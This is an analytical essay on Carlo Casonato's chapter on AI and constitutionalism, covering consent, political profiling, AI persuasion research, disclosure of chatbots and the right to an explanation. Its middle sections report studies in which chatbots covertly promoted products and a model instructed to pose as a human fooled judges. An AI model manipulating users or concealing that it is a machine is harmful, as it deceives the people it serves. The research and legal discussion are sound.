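# Carlo Casonato's "AI and Constitutionalism: The Challenges Ahead" (2021)

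## The chapter, its origins and its central idea

*AI and Constitutionalism: The Challenges Ahead* (2021) is a book chapter by the Italian legal scholar Carlo Casonato on what constitutional law can contribute to the regulation of artificial intelligence. In 23 pages, he discusses big data and consent, the power of a few large companies, political profiling, equality, and the use of machines to make decisions about people. He ends by proposing five new "human" rights for anyone who deals with AI. His underlying claim is that the principles of constitutionalism, which developed as limits on kings and parliaments, can also guide AI.

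Casonato is professor of comparative constitutional law at the University of Trento, where he also holds a Jean Monnet Chair (an EU-funded teaching post) in the EU law of artificial intelligence. He founded and edits the *BioLaw Journal* and has served on Italy's National Bioethics Committee. This background in law and medicine probably explains why the chapter has so many hospital examples.

### The Paris forum and the book

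The chapter followed the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, held in Paris on 28–30 October 2019 during France's G7 presidency and under the patronage of President Emmanuel Macron. According to *Responsible development of KI*, a press release from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the participants agreed at the end to seek growth and well-being through AI, protection for democratic values and institutions, and a "human-centred" approach to AI that starts from human rights. Casonato sat on the 35-member programme committee, which consisted mostly of computer scientists, including Stuart Russell and Fei-Fei Li.

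The two chairs of that committee then edited *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* (Braunschweig and Ghallab, 2021), which collects chapters by the organizers and moderators of the Forum's debates. They meant it to support the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that fourteen countries and the European Union launched in June 2020 to give governments expert advice. Their preface addresses scientists, technologists, humanists and "concerned individuals", but Springer published the book in its series *Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence*, whose regular readers are computer scientists, so Casonato had to explain constitutional law to people who had mostly never studied it.

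In their introduction, Braunschweig and Ghallab present the chapter as a new perspective on the viewpoints of the earlier chapters, "regarding regulations, democracy, anthropology and human rights", with examples mainly from justice, health and medicine. They also describe every chapter as a synthesis of talks and debates at the Forum. That description fits Casonato's chapter only loosely, since he refers to the other chapters only a handful of times and had published the substance of his own five months before the Forum met in Paris. *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto costituzionale* (Casonato 2019), a thirty-page essay in an Italian journal of comparative public law, dealt with big data, privacy and consent, profiling, democratic pluralism and equality. The abstract of the English chapter lists the same topics in the same order. The essay also named the "decision paradigm" as the main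 issue of AI, and the chapter restates this as the question of who or what, human or machine, should make the decision.

### Constitutionalism and constitution-oriented AI

Constitutionalism is the doctrine that law must limit power and guarantee people's basic rights against it. Having a constitution is not enough, since a dictatorship can adopt one and ignore it.

Casonato's chapter starts from two traditions, which he takes from the political theorist Richard Bellamy. Political constitutionalism deals with mixed government and representative democracy, or who governs and how the parts of a government balance one another. Legal constitutionalism deals with limits on power and guarantees of fundamental rights. Casonato thinks the two have grown together, because a country that wants to stay democratic has to separate and limit powers and protect rights. He sums up the combined idea with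 Article 16 of the French Declaration of 1789, under which a society has no constitution unless it both guarantees rights and separates powers. He then adds a point on which most of the chapter depends, that powers need limits "in all their new forms" and rights need protection even in areas where nobody has needed it before.

Constitution-oriented AI is AI whose rules and uses follow constitutional principles. Casonato offers the term as the legal name for human-centered AI, the more familiar phrase for AI that serves people and respects their rights. The Italian version, *AI costituzionalmente orientata*, probably echoes a common expression among Italian lawyers. When a statute allows several readings, courts should prefer the "constitution-oriented" interpretation, the one that agrees with the constitution. By analogy, when people could build or use AI in several ways, the law should steer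 them towards the way that agrees with constitutional principles. The idea does not require any particular kind of software. Casonato also counts the Italian state's constitutional duty to promote scientific and technical research among the principles that should guide AI, so the idea is not purely restrictive.

Casonato warns early on that there are many "AIs". A robot vacuum cleaner, a car assembly robot and a military drone raise different legal questions, and rules written for one will seldom suit another, so it makes little sense to speak of a single "AI Law". He therefore concentrates on machine learning software and a few sensitive uses, chiefly political profiling, medicine and justice. This warning is slightly at odds with his list of rights, which he assigns to every human who comes into contact with AI. He reduces the tension by attaching conditions. For instance, the right to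 an explanation covers only decisions that significantly affect a person, and he wants privacy law to be stricter online and looser in medical research.

### The argument

Casonato does not number his premises, but the reasoning in the chapter runs roughly as follows.

1. Constitutions exist to limit power and guarantee rights, and the holders of power change over time. Constitutional law dealt first with the king, then with judges and parliament, then with the power to amend a constitution, and perhaps even with the constituent power, which is the power to make a constitution in the first place.

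2. AI affects both power and rights. Very few companies have the money and the technical ability to run it on a large scale, and the data they can process with it makes them stronger still. Casonato fears that they will become "the new Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state. Meanwhile AI allows companies and governments to profile people in detail, it can reproduce and amplify inequality, and it can take over decisions about medical treatment or criminal sentences.

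3. Existing protections fall short. The traditional controls apply to the legislature, the executive and the judiciary, and economic power slips past them. Individual consent, the main legal tool for protecting privacy, has become a fiction online, yet the GDPR (the EU's data protection regulation, in force since 2018) still relies on it.

4. Constitutional law should therefore reach the new holders of power, and the list of rights should grow. Casonato regards new rights as "one of the means of limiting powers". A person who can demand reasons, or can insist that a human take part in a decision, has some hold over whoever runs the machine.

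The five rights are a right to know whether one is dealing with a human or a machine, a right to a clear explanation of a machine's result, a right to decisions with a significant human component, a reshaped right to privacy, and a right to free education about AI. Casonato writes "human" in quotation marks because he means rights that people hold "before machines". The parallel Italian phrase, *di fronte a* ("in the face of"), clarifies the ambiguous English: he means rights that people can invoke when they face a machine, not rights that rank humans ahead of machines.

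The argument is weakest where it moves from the power of companies to the rights of individuals. None of the five rights addresses market concentration. A company could announce that its chatbot is a machine, explain its decisions and employ human reviewers, and still dominate its market. It might even gain from such duties, since a large firm can bear the cost more easily than a small one. Casonato points to the EU's Digital Services Act for the economic side of the problem, and says the European Commission proposed it at the beginning of 2020. The Commission in fact published that proposal in December 2020, alongside a separate Digital Markets Act, which regulates the "gatekeepers" he mentions. His source was a programme of intentions by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. He thus mostly says that somebody must control the new Leviathan, while his detailed proposals concern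 the individual's position.

### What changed between the Italian and the English text

Casonato had already made much of the same argument to Italian lawyers in *Costituzione e intelligenza artificiale* (2019), a fifteen-page article in the *BioLaw Journal*. It condenses parts of the longer essay of May 2019 and arranges them by the articles of the Italian Constitution. It starts with Article 1 (democracy and the sovereignty of the people), then discusses Article 4 (work), Article 3 (equality) together with Articles 32 (health) and 111 (the reasons that courts must give), and later Article 41 (private enterprise). The people who wrote the Constitution in 1946 and 1947 could not have foreseen AI, so Casonato relies on what he calls the adaptive capacity of its principles, which have already been applied in many other fields.

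The English chapter relies mainly on general principles and moves the articles of the Italian Constitution into footnotes and passing examples, or drops them. This weakens its argument about court judgments. Article 111 requires Italian courts to give reasons for their decisions, but machine learning systems are often black boxes, meaning that not even their makers can trace how an input led to an output. In the Italian article, Casonato concludes that anyone could challenge a judgment that a court had entrusted to AI, because it would lack the reasons Article 111 requires, and that this makes every system of automated justice substantially unconstitutional. In the English chapter, the duty to give reasons becomes "a general constitutional principle", with Article 111 cited in a footnote as an example, and the black box is "a great problem for the legitimacy" of AI-driven judgments. This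 is a weaker and vaguer claim than unconstitutionality, but Casonato could hardly have used Article 111 to call automated justice unconstitutional in countries it does not bind, such as Canada or Japan.

In its pages on work, Casonato's Italian text derives duties from the Constitution, including better vocational training and a labour market ready for AI. Article 1 declares Italy a republic founded on labour, and Article 4 requires the state to promote the conditions that make the right to work effective. The English text keeps the economics but omits these duties, and adds Oxfam's figures on world inequality and a plea to narrow the gap between countries that can invest in AI and those that cannot. It also turns a shift between kinds of work into a net loss of jobs. In the Italian text, demand for repetitive jobs that need few digital skills falls from 40 to 30 per cent over ten years,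 while demand for highly technological jobs rises from 40 to 50 per cent. The English text refers instead to "an initial loss of jobs (at least 10%)", though in both texts Casonato expects the first effect on total employment to be negative.

The most consequential omission is Article 41 of the Italian Constitution, which lets private enterprise operate freely provided that it does not conflict with social utility or harm safety, liberty and human dignity. For an Italian lawyer, this article answers the objection that constitutional rights traditionally protect people against the state and so should not bind private companies. Casonato can reply that the Constitution itself limits private business, and he proposes to apply those limits to companies that handle personal data. In English he argues by analogy with labour law, where the state protects employees because they are too weak to bargain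 alone with a large employer. The analogy is good and works outside Italy, but it does not supply a constitutional rule, so the chapter's case for controlling private power rests more heavily on the general spirit of constitutionalism.

The chapter also omits some of the more vivid Italian passages. In these, Casonato remarked, half in jest, that an algorithm might make the perfect "natural judge" of Article 25, impartial and fixed in advance, and asked whether one would appeal against it to a more powerful computer. He suggested that Article 11, by which Italy repudiates war, stands in the way of targeted killing by drones. He also warned that political manipulation could leave sovereignty with the people in name while others exercised it.

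The English chapter adds a section on monopoly power, a discussion of consent in medical research, and examples from the Covid-19 pandemic. It also adds rights to privacy and education. The 2019 Italian version lists three rights: to an explanation, to know whether one is dealing with a human or a machine, and to have a human take part in decisions. It discusses privacy and mentions education at the end, but does not list either as a right.

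The general version is relevant to more people, but it legally binds fewer of them. A court can apply an article of a constitution, but a principle of constitutionalism has no such force until a legislature or court writes it into the law of a particular place.

### Can old principles adapt?

Few scholars have discussed the chapter. Trento's record of it showed two citations in Scopus on 15 May 2026, and the record of the Italian article showed four in November 2025. Scopus's coverage of law books and journals in Italian is patchy, so both figures are probably too low, but they do not suggest a large debate.

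Matej Avbelj, of New University in Slovenia, argues in *Reconceptualizing Constitutionalism in the AI Run Algorithmic Society* (2024) that AI has made conventional theories of constitutionalism obsolete. Avbelj cites Casonato's chapter in a footnote as an example of research on AI and fundamental rights. Avbelj thinks such research offers "practical adaptations" when the concept of constitutionalism itself needs rethinking.

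Avbelj defines constitutionalism more broadly than Casonato does, as the way a political community imagines and understands itself. Avbelj argues that technology changes this self-understanding much as discoveries overturn scientific theories in Thomas Kuhn's history of science, and considers the institutional, political and philosophical dimensions of the modern constitution. Institutionally, it presupposes a sovereign state with a monopoly of law over its territory, but global companies now rival states, and AI may become a further power alongside the branches of government. Politically, it presupposes that the people rule themselves, but algorithms may leave them no room to disobey. Philosophically, it centres on the individual human being and relies on public reasoning, whereas AI works by correlation and may one day produce artificial subjects who claim a share in making the constitution.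 Avbelj concludes that humans are losing their monopoly over the construction of social reality.

If this is right, Casonato's first premise is doubtful, because there may be no stable set of principles left to extend. But he could fairly reply that the comparison with Kuhn applies to theories that describe the world, which fail when the world turns out to be different. "Power must have legal limits" is a norm, and a company that escapes every limit breaks it without refuting it. Avbelj's account of the modern constitution mixes descriptions with norms. Its claim that states control all law on their territory is a description and may well be out of date, but Casonato does not need it. His definition requires only that law limit power and guarantee rights, and by his own account the targets of those limits have already changed several times.

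Avbelj also concedes, at the end of the article, that the four functions of constitutionalism are weakened and yet "more than ever before indispensable". Constitutionalism founds a political community, lets it govern itself, limits power, and gives people hope of a better public life. The third function is Casonato's premise almost word for word. Casonato later argued, in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il diritto pubblico comparato ed europeo* (2022), that both the limitation of powers and the guarantee of rights must adjust to AI, with new powers to limit and new rights to guarantee. AI has advanced far beyond the narrow systems that Avbelj called "weak" in 2024, but no country counts artificial subjects among the people in whose name it governs.

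The objection still holds where regulation must cross borders. Avbelj suspects that a reformed constitutionalism could work within states and within the European Union, but that the world beyond them needs some other theory. Casonato saw the same difficulty in 2019, when he wrote in the Italian article that regulation would have to work globally because data in the cloud moves so easily. The conclusion of the English chapter omits that remark, though it would have fit better there. His principles can guide a legislature's aims, but they do not establish which legislature has authority over a company that operates worldwide.

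It is also doubtful how much the principles settle even where they apply. Casonato proposed three rights in 2019, five in 2021 and four in *Unlocking the Synergy* (2023), which treats informed consent and non-discrimination separately, as old principles that need adjustment. A list that varies like this does not follow strictly from the idea of limited power. That idea gives a reason to look for new rights, but each one has to be justified by the particular harm it would prevent and by whether it would work.

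## Personal data, consent and political profiling

### From scattered data to a profile

Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to infer or predict someone's traits, preferences or behaviour. Casonato points out that people leave data behind when they go online, pay by card, deal with a public office, change television channel or walk past a facial recognition camera. He cites a forecast of 44 trillion gigabytes of data in circulation in 2020, growing by 40 per cent a year. This is too much for any human to make sense of, but machine learning software can link the records, find patterns in them and build a profile that may cover a person's politics, health, sexual orientation, solvency or likelihood of committing a crime. Whoever holds the profile can use it to predict, and sometimes influence, what that person will do next.

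In his 2019 Italian article, Casonato cautioned that profiling reaches very deep into a person's identity but is not always accurate, a caution the chapter lacks. Accuracy matters because the same profile may later be used in a mortgage application or a job interview, where a mistake can do real damage.

Few companies can run AI on this scale. Casonato cites a 2017 list by the American law professor Ryan Calo, which names Google, Facebook, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Baidu "and a few others". *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading chatbot models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Of these four companies, only Google appears by name on Calo's list. The group is still small, but it has new members, so its power is probably less settled than the image of a new Leviathan suggests.

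Constitutions mainly divide and limit the power of the state. Casonato compares the new companies with the great capitalist firms of the twentieth century, which the law also found hard to locate and restrain. But size alone is a weak reason for constitutional limits, since ordinary competition law also deals with large firms. Casonato gives a better reason in *Unlocking the Synergy*, where he observes that private companies have begun to perform public functions in areas such as education, healthcare and justice. A public hospital has constitutional duties to its patients when it decides whom to treat first, and it would be strange if those duties ended because the hospital had bought the decision from a software company.

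### Why consent fails

Informed consent is supposed to let each person decide who may use their data. It comes from the liberal tradition, in which individuals control the limits of their own rights and may waive them. Casonato argues that online, this tool for keeping data private now does the opposite, giving companies permission to collect it. Everyone accepts the terms of apps without reading them, and everyone knows it, so he calls the result "consciously misinformed consent".

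Suppose a woman installs a free recipe app. She accepts the long terms without reading them, because the app will not open otherwise and she wants to cook dinner. One clause lets the developer share her searches and location with its "partners". Over the next month she looks up which cheeses are safe in pregnancy, stops searching for cocktails and visits a clinic. A data broker links these records to her supermarket loyalty card, infers that she is pregnant and sells that inference to advertisers. She has told nobody, and no single record shows that she is pregnant, yet the broker can point to her consent. She could complain to a regulator, but only if she found out. Reading the terms would hardly have helped, because they list the data the app collects and cannot list everything somebody might later infer from it.

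Casonato's criticism of the GDPR is too harsh. He describes consent as the cornerstone of the regulation, and the regulation as useless against abuses of AI online. But consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing data, and some duties, such as collecting no more data than a purpose requires, apply to a company regardless of what its users have agreed to. His criticism holds better for the many services that do rely on users consenting with a tap of the screen.

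In the Italian article, Casonato proposes keeping consent but reinforcing it with the public limits that Article 41 sets on private business, such as respect for human dignity. In the example, such a limit could forbid brokers from selling inferences about pregnancy, even if the woman had accepted the terms. The chapter omits this remedy and only calls for a debate on better tools. That is a pity, because a limit that applies regardless of consent is the only one of his ideas that would clearly have helped her.

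Casonato thinks medical research has the opposite problem, because its consent rules are too strict. A patient who gives a sample to a biobank (a store of biological material for research) traditionally agrees to one study. Years later, researchers may want to compare that sample with thousands of others, perhaps to study a disease that did not exist when the patient signed, such as Covid-19. Asking everyone again would be slow, and for a rare disease the loss of a few samples could ruin the study. He suggests letting patients agree in advance to all trials on the same disease, or to any trial that an ethics committee approves. He also considers presuming that patients consent unless they opt out, once they have received general information and personal counselling.

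Casonato's proposal for presumed consent in medical research differs in its safeguards from the online consent he calls a fiction. A patient who never opts out may understand as little as a user who taps "accept", but Casonato wants ethics committees to review every trial thoroughly and the law to ensure that pharmaceutical companies use the data for medical progress and not just for profit. Both online and in medical research, he moves some of the responsibility from the individual to public bodies.

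### From profiling to the ballot box

Online shops show people more of what they already like. Casonato fears that political campaigns will do the same with opinions, until citizens live in a "bubble democracy" and regard their own ideas as the only reasonable ones. He warns that people may not realise someone has selected their information, that they can hardly check whether it is reliable, and that the variety of sources on which free political competition depends shrinks.

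Some evidence suggests that people miss this kind of steering, although it comes from shopping rather than politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had chatbots promote particular products. Only 22.3 per cent of users noticed any bias, and this fell to 14.6 per cent when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent. Most participants also kept their choices after learning of the persuasion.

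Casonato's point that the black box makes information hard to check is less convincing as he puts it. Readers can check a false unemployment figure just as easily whether a newspaper editor or an inscrutable algorithm showed it to them. But the black box does hide the selection, including everything that readers were never shown.

Casonato goes further in the Italian article than in the chapter, warning that sovereignty could formally remain with the people but in substance pass to whoever could influence enough voters to change the result of an election. He thinks this would also threaten the freedom and secrecy of the vote.

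Filter bubbles alone do not easily support the claim that AI can decide elections. A feed that only confirms what people already believe may make them more extreme, but it gives them no reason to change sides. Deciding an election would require converting opponents, or persuading supporters to vote and opponents to stay at home. The argument therefore needs separate evidence that AI can change what voters think or do.

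### Cambridge Analytica

The obvious evidence in 2019 was the Cambridge Analytica case. The British political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Casonato mentions its "probable" influence on the 2016 American presidential election and the Brexit referendum, and notes that the company admitted to working on more than 200 elections around the world.

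He also cites the findings of the Italian data protection authority, which fined Facebook one million euros in June 2019. Fifty-seven Italians had installed the quiz app through their Facebook accounts. Because Facebook let them share their friends' data, the app also acquired the data of 214,077 other Italian users, about 3,750 for each person who installed it. These users had not installed the app, heard about the transfer or agreed to it. This failure of consent is even worse than the one in the recipe app, because almost none of these people had any terms to read.

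None of this shows that Cambridge Analytica changed anyone's vote. In October 2020 the British Information Commissioner reported that the company had not been involved in the Brexit campaign beyond some early enquiries. The official findings support Casonato's argument about consent much better than his argument about sovereignty. He was prudent to leave both the company and the sovereignty argument out of the English chapter.

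In a more recent case, described in Simoncini's *The Constitutional Dimension of AI* (2026), Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election because of an aggressive disinformation campaign on social media. The judges evidently took the danger seriously, but their ruling does not measure the effect on voters either, because a court can find an election unfair without knowing how many people changed their minds.

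### How persuasive is AI?

The most thorough experimental comparison of AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

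The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than ordinary people. Among participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, against 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

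Much of the models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote nearly 300 words per message, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human message length and speed, the models did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as the accurate ones. So Casonato was right to worry about checking, though the number of claims arriving at once makes it harder than the black box does.

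These results make political manipulation more plausible but weaken its link with profiling. The models persuaded people with a great many arguments, without needing a detailed file on each voter. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested the link directly and found that individually tailored messages were little more persuasive than a single generic one. Simoncini, however, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 became much more persuasive when given a person's age, gender, education and occupation. The evidence is mixed, but privacy law alone would probably not solve the problem, since a campaign could persuade people it knew almost nothing about.

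Some findings suggest that someone could decide an election this way. Chen and colleagues found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots persuade better than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes experiments by Hause Lin's team in which a six-minute chat moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), several members of Hackenburg's team report sizable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

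But the effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A shift of 1.9 points on a scale of agreement also does not mean that 1.9 per cent of voters change sides. Reach is another problem, because giving a million voters a 14-minute conversation would take about 233,000 hours. Software can hold its side of the conversations cheaply, but voters would have to spend that time reading and replying, which the researchers had paid their participants to do.

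A campaign would therefore have to hold many conversations close to polling day and hope that its rivals were not doing the same with equally good models. The companies that build the models may therefore matter more than the campaigns that use them. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, a developer could favour one side in an election by deciding which positions its model will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to it. Such a developer would be much closer to Casonato's new Leviathan than Cambridge Analytica was, although so far this is only a possibility.

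### The right to discontinuity

In 2023 Casonato proposed a right to discontinuity as a remedy for the bubble. Platforms profile what he calls the "historical self", the holidays people have booked, the films they have chosen and the opinions they have expressed, and then recommend more of the same. He calls this "conservative profiling" because it is based only on the past. The right would allow people to leave that past self behind and encounter things that contradict it. In the 2021 chapter he describes the same bubble but calls only for critical thinking that would direct AI towards diversity and dialogue.

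EU law now contains a similar but narrower rule. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. These systems suggest information to users or decide what appears first. Users can thus turn off recommendations based on a profile of their past behaviour. The alternative may be no more varied, since a chronological feed is just as one-sided for someone who follows only like-minded accounts. Users must also find and choose this option, and those who accept terms without reading them probably leave their settings alone too.

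The right Casonato proposes would require more, because somebody would have to show people material they had not asked for. He does not explain who would choose it. If the platform chose, it would gain more of the influence he wants to limit, and if the state chose, many people would reasonably object. The benefit is also uncertain. Argyle and colleagues found that persuasive messages could moderate some people's political attitudes, but had weaker and inconsistent effects on their democratic respect for opponents. A more varied feed might change what people think about a policy and still leave them hostile to those who disagree.

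### Regulating before products spread

The Italian article ends with more general advice. Casonato writes that the law should set rules "by design", building them into the technology from the start, rather than react to each new application. It should also work globally, and the public should learn about the potential and risks of AI from an early age. Of these proposals, the chapter keeps only education, which it makes a right and possibly also a duty, with compulsory teaching from elementary school onwards and further training for adults. Casonato also recommends regulatory impact assessments, which study the likely effects of a rule. These may help a legislature write a better law, but they do not oblige a company to do anything before it releases a product.

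The case for education has some support. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a brief warning makes people more resistant to persuasion. This is a poor argument for a compulsory school subject, which would be far slower and more expensive, but it suggests that knowing about a technique can help people who cannot check every claim.

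Andrea Simoncini, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Florence, takes the idea of acting early much further. Simoncini argues that constitutions limited first the king and then the state, and must now limit "cybernetic" power, the public or private ability to govern people as one governs machines, by controlling the information they receive. This power shapes what people want, rather than pressuring them from outside as a police force or an employer does. Freedom of expression protects people who want to voice their thoughts, but does little for them if someone else has shaped those thoughts. Simoncini quotes the Italian jurist Michele Ainis, whom Casonato had also quoted in 2019: "We are no longer free to think our own thoughts".

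Casonato and Simoncini differ over what is new. Casonato argues that constitutional law has to extend familiar limits to new holders of power. Simoncini sees the power itself as new in kind, so constitutional values remain valid but the usual ways of enforcing them no longer suffice. Simoncini proposes a "hybrid constitutionalism" that engineers and lawyers would write together and build into systems before anyone uses them. Education matters here too, but mainly professional education, in which lawyers would learn how the technology works and engineers would learn to treat non-discrimination or transparency as a design requirement, much like a physical constraint.

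The persuasion experiments give some support to this account of power, since people changed their minds without threat or force. But the effects faded, which suggests that Ainis's sentence is too strong. Simoncini also believes that it is too late to regulate a technology effectively once it has spread. The Digital Services Act is at least a partial counterexample, because platforms had used recommender systems for years before the EU made them offer an alternative. Acting early is also difficult, because engineers at the companies whose power Casonato wants to limit would have to build constitutional values into their products. Someone outside those companies would still have to inspect the result.

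## The rights to know that one faces a machine and why it decided

The first two rights on Casonato's list give people who deal with an AI system some power to ask questions. The right to know concerns who or what is answering them, and the right to an explanation concerns the reasons for a result.

Casonato attaches different conditions to the two rights. The right to know that one faces a machine applies however minor the matter is, and he does not specify who must provide the information. The right to an explanation covers only decisions with a significant effect, but these may be "public or private", so people can invoke it against a company as well as a public office. A loan applicant may know that a computer rejected the application without knowing why. Someone who asks a chatbot about a shop's opening hours has no decision to question, but may still want to know whether a person or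 a machine is answering.

### A patient and a chatbot

Suppose a man writes late at night to his clinic's chat service. A chatbot called "Anna" replies within seconds, asks how he is sleeping and refers to what he wrote last week. He believes Anna is a nurse and tells it that he has stopped taking his antidepressants and is drinking again.

Casonato first bases the right to know on control over personal information. A machine could immediately send everything the man writes to the cloud, and he would lose control of it without realising. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a human nurse would type the same facts into a medical record, which may also be stored in the cloud. The more important difference is that nurses have a duty of professional secrecy, which the man probably relies on when he confides in Anna. If he knew that Anna was software, he might at least ask who else could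 read the conversation.

Misplaced trust is a better ground for the right to know that one faces a machine. Casonato fears that people who mistake a machine for a human will expect empathy it cannot give. The man may expect Anna to worry about him, mention him to the doctor in the morning, or telephone if he stops replying. If the software does none of this, his mistake is dangerous, because he thinks he has told somebody and may see no need to tell anyone else. Casonato concedes in a footnote that such confusion can do good in a few specific areas. A lonely patient might prefer not to know, but the clinic cannot easily tell in advance which patients would.

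The last ground is dignity, which would apply even if Anna gave excellent advice and kept every secret. Casonato quotes a UNESCO report on robotics, according to which dignity belongs to human beings and not to robots, so people should not confuse the two. This does not explain why mistaking a robot for a person harms the person's dignity. Presumably it does so because the clinic got the man to confide in Anna by letting him believe she was human. The clinic would then be responsible for the wrong, rather than the chatbot, which suggests that the clinic or its supplier should have the duty to inform him.

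### Can people tell the difference?

The right to know that one faces a machine would matter little if people could tell for themselves. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, tested whether they can in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They used the three-party version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge chats by text with a human and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the human. The judges were 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and each conversation lasted five minutes.

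When Jones and Bergen instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges choosing between it and a real person picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, was picked 56 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Without a character to play, GPT-4.5 was picked only 36 per cent of the time.

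These judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to identify it. The patient in the example has no such warning, so he would probably do worse, and companies have released much stronger models since. However, five minutes of small talk is an easier test for a machine than months of conversation, which might eventually reveal what it is. The effect of the instructions also matters for the law, because whoever sets up the chatbot largely decides whether it passes for human and can remove the confusion with one sentence.

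### From an ethical question to Article 50

Casonato cites a 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The group only asked whether people have a right to know if they are dealing with a human or an AI artefact. When Casonato returned to the subject in *Unlocking the Synergy* (2023), Article 52 of the draft AI Act contained a duty to inform them. He now described the right to know as "a new version of informed consent".

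That is an odd choice for someone who considers online consent a fiction. If a supplier put the words "Anna is an AI system" on page 19 of its terms, the patient would never see them. But the notice is short enough to appear at the top of the chat, and he needs no technical knowledge to understand it. The right to know can therefore work where consent fails, provided the notice appears outside the terms.

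Article 50 of the final AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, clearly and no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. Given Jones and Bergen's results, a provider would struggle to argue that people in a humanlike text chat are obviously dealing with AI.

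This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes, and the European Commission has published guidelines on it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed other parts of the AI Act. For Article 50, it gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as synthetic. The Slovenian communications regulator AKOS confirms that the delay does not cover systems that talk directly to people.

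Article 50 is narrower than Casonato's right in two respects. First, it imposes a duty on providers, enforced by public authorities, but gives the patient no personal claim against the clinic. Second, it covers only direct interaction. Suppose a real nurse called Anna lets software draft her replies and presses "send" after a glance. The patient is nominally talking to a human, but the sympathy he values comes from a machine. Casonato's choice between "human or artificial" does not settle this case either. A French law of 2021, which he cites in *Unlocking the Synergy*, handles it better because it requires doctors who use AI to make sure that the patient knows about its use and the resulting interpretation, even if the patient never interacts with the AI directly.

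### The black box and the duty to give reasons

The right to an explanation is harder to satisfy, because the people who run a black box may not know why it decided as it did. A neural network consists of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Casonato says ChatGPT has 175 billion of them. An engineer can look up any parameter, but a single one seldom corresponds to a reason a person would recognise, such as "this applicant missed two payments". This problem is different from secrecy, since a company can also hide a simple formula that anybody could understand.

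As a result, Casonato argues, nobody can check whether the machine's steps were correct or find the one that went wrong. It is also hard to decide whether the manufacturer, the programmer, the owner or the user should be held responsible for the damage. He extends his doubts about the legitimacy of unexplained judgments to medical decisions, such as which patient gets an intensive care bed.

Casonato's remedy builds on the duty to give reasons, which binds Italian courts under Article 111 and Italian administrative bodies under a 1990 law. In his 2019 Italian article, he proposes extending this duty to every public or private decision that may affect a person's legal position. In the English chapter, the test is whether a decision "significantly affects us", which is probably broader. For example, a hospital algorithm that moves someone down a waiting list may affect them significantly without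 changing their legal position.

The extension is modest for public bodies. Casonato cites a ruling by Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, that people are entitled to a thorough explanation of an algorithm's "technical formula" and of the legal rules underlying it. They need to know how the algorithm works, but do not always need its source code.

The step is much bigger for private decisions. Courts give reasons because they can take away liberty or property, and because the losing party needs something to appeal against. A landlord who rejects an applicant out of dislike usually owes no reasons. It seems strange to require an explanation from a bank that uses software but not from a bank manager who refuses a loan on a hunch. The best justification is probably scale. A manager's prejudice affects the customers of one branch, but a faulty scoring system may turn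 down the same kind of person at every branch, and perhaps at every bank that buys it. Without reasons, those people can't discover that they have the same complaint. This argument rests on the power of whoever runs the system, so it fits Casonato's general theory better than the analogy with judges does.

### What a useful explanation contains

Suppose Marta applies for a loan of €15,000. The bank's software estimates an 11 per cent chance that she will default, and the bank refuses everyone above 8 per cent. Neither a letter citing "insufficient creditworthiness" nor a printout of the software's parameters would help her understand why she was refused.

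A useful letter would list the data the software used, such as Marta's income, debts, payment history and time in her present job. It would include the factors that counted most against her, which were repayments that take 45 per cent of her income and two missed payments on her file. It would also explain that if repayments took 35 per cent of her income, the estimate would have been 7 per cent and the bank would have lent her the money. Marta could then pay off a credit card and apply again. If one of the missed payments belonged to another woman with the same name, Marta could have her file corrected. If her postcode affected the decision, she could ask whether it was a proxy for ethnicity.

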